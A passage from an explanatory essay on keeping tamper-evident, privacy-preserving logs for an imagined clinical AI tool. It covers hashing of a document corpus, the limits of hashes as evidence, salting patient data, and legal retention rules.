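The maker can protect the corpus in a similar way. It hashes every passage, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the whole corpus. For a corpus of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) passages, this takes 20 rounds of pairing. To prove that a particular passage was included, the maker needs only that passage and 20 hashes. If the 2025 label was in the corpus on the day of the wrong dose, the maker could now prove it, provided that the hospital had received the corpus hash that day and the maker had kept the passage and the 20 hashes.

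However, a hash can't restore lost documents. The hospital can use it to check whether an old backup the maker finds is the right one, but without a backup the hash is of little use to the pharmacist, so the maker also has to store the old files.

Hashes make it harder for someone to change the evidence before an expert examines it. They can't establish whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it or influenced the model, and even a complete and unaltered log is no evidence that the answer was true. In the tavoridine case, every hash could match while the dose was twice what it should have been.

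### Keeping logs without exposing patients

A useful log of the tavoridine answer contains the doctor's question and the full prompt, which may include the patient's name, kidney function and other illnesses. Each additional copy of the log increases the risk of a leak. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to monitoring AI, and argues that these obstacles are greater for monitoring each query than for monitoring a model's training.

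The law requires organisations to keep logs but also restricts how they handle personal data. The US HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to protect that data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as the data's purpose requires. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

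Tamper-evident logs make deletion harder, because removing an old entry also removes the text that an auditor needs to recalculate its hash. A common solution is to store patient data separately and put only its hash in the log, as Alu and Oluwadare proposed for their clinical system. The hospital can then delete the data without breaking the log's chain of hashes.

But a plain hash can reveal the data to someone who guesses the contents. Suppose each entry consists of one of 1,000 patients, one of 150 filtration rates and one of 2,000 drugs in a fixed format. That makes 300 million combinations, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and look for a match. The software therefore needs to add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, and store the salt with the patient data. Once the hospital deletes the salt and the data, guessing is no longer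 practical. The remaining hash shows that an entry existed, but the pharmacist can no longer find out what the doctor asked.

The hospital therefore has to decide how long an investigation might reasonably need the patient's data. Six months may be too short if harm appears slowly or a lawsuit comes years later. The corpus of published labels and guidelines contains no patient data, so the maker of the imagined tool could have kept last month's version indefinitely without risking the patient's privacy.
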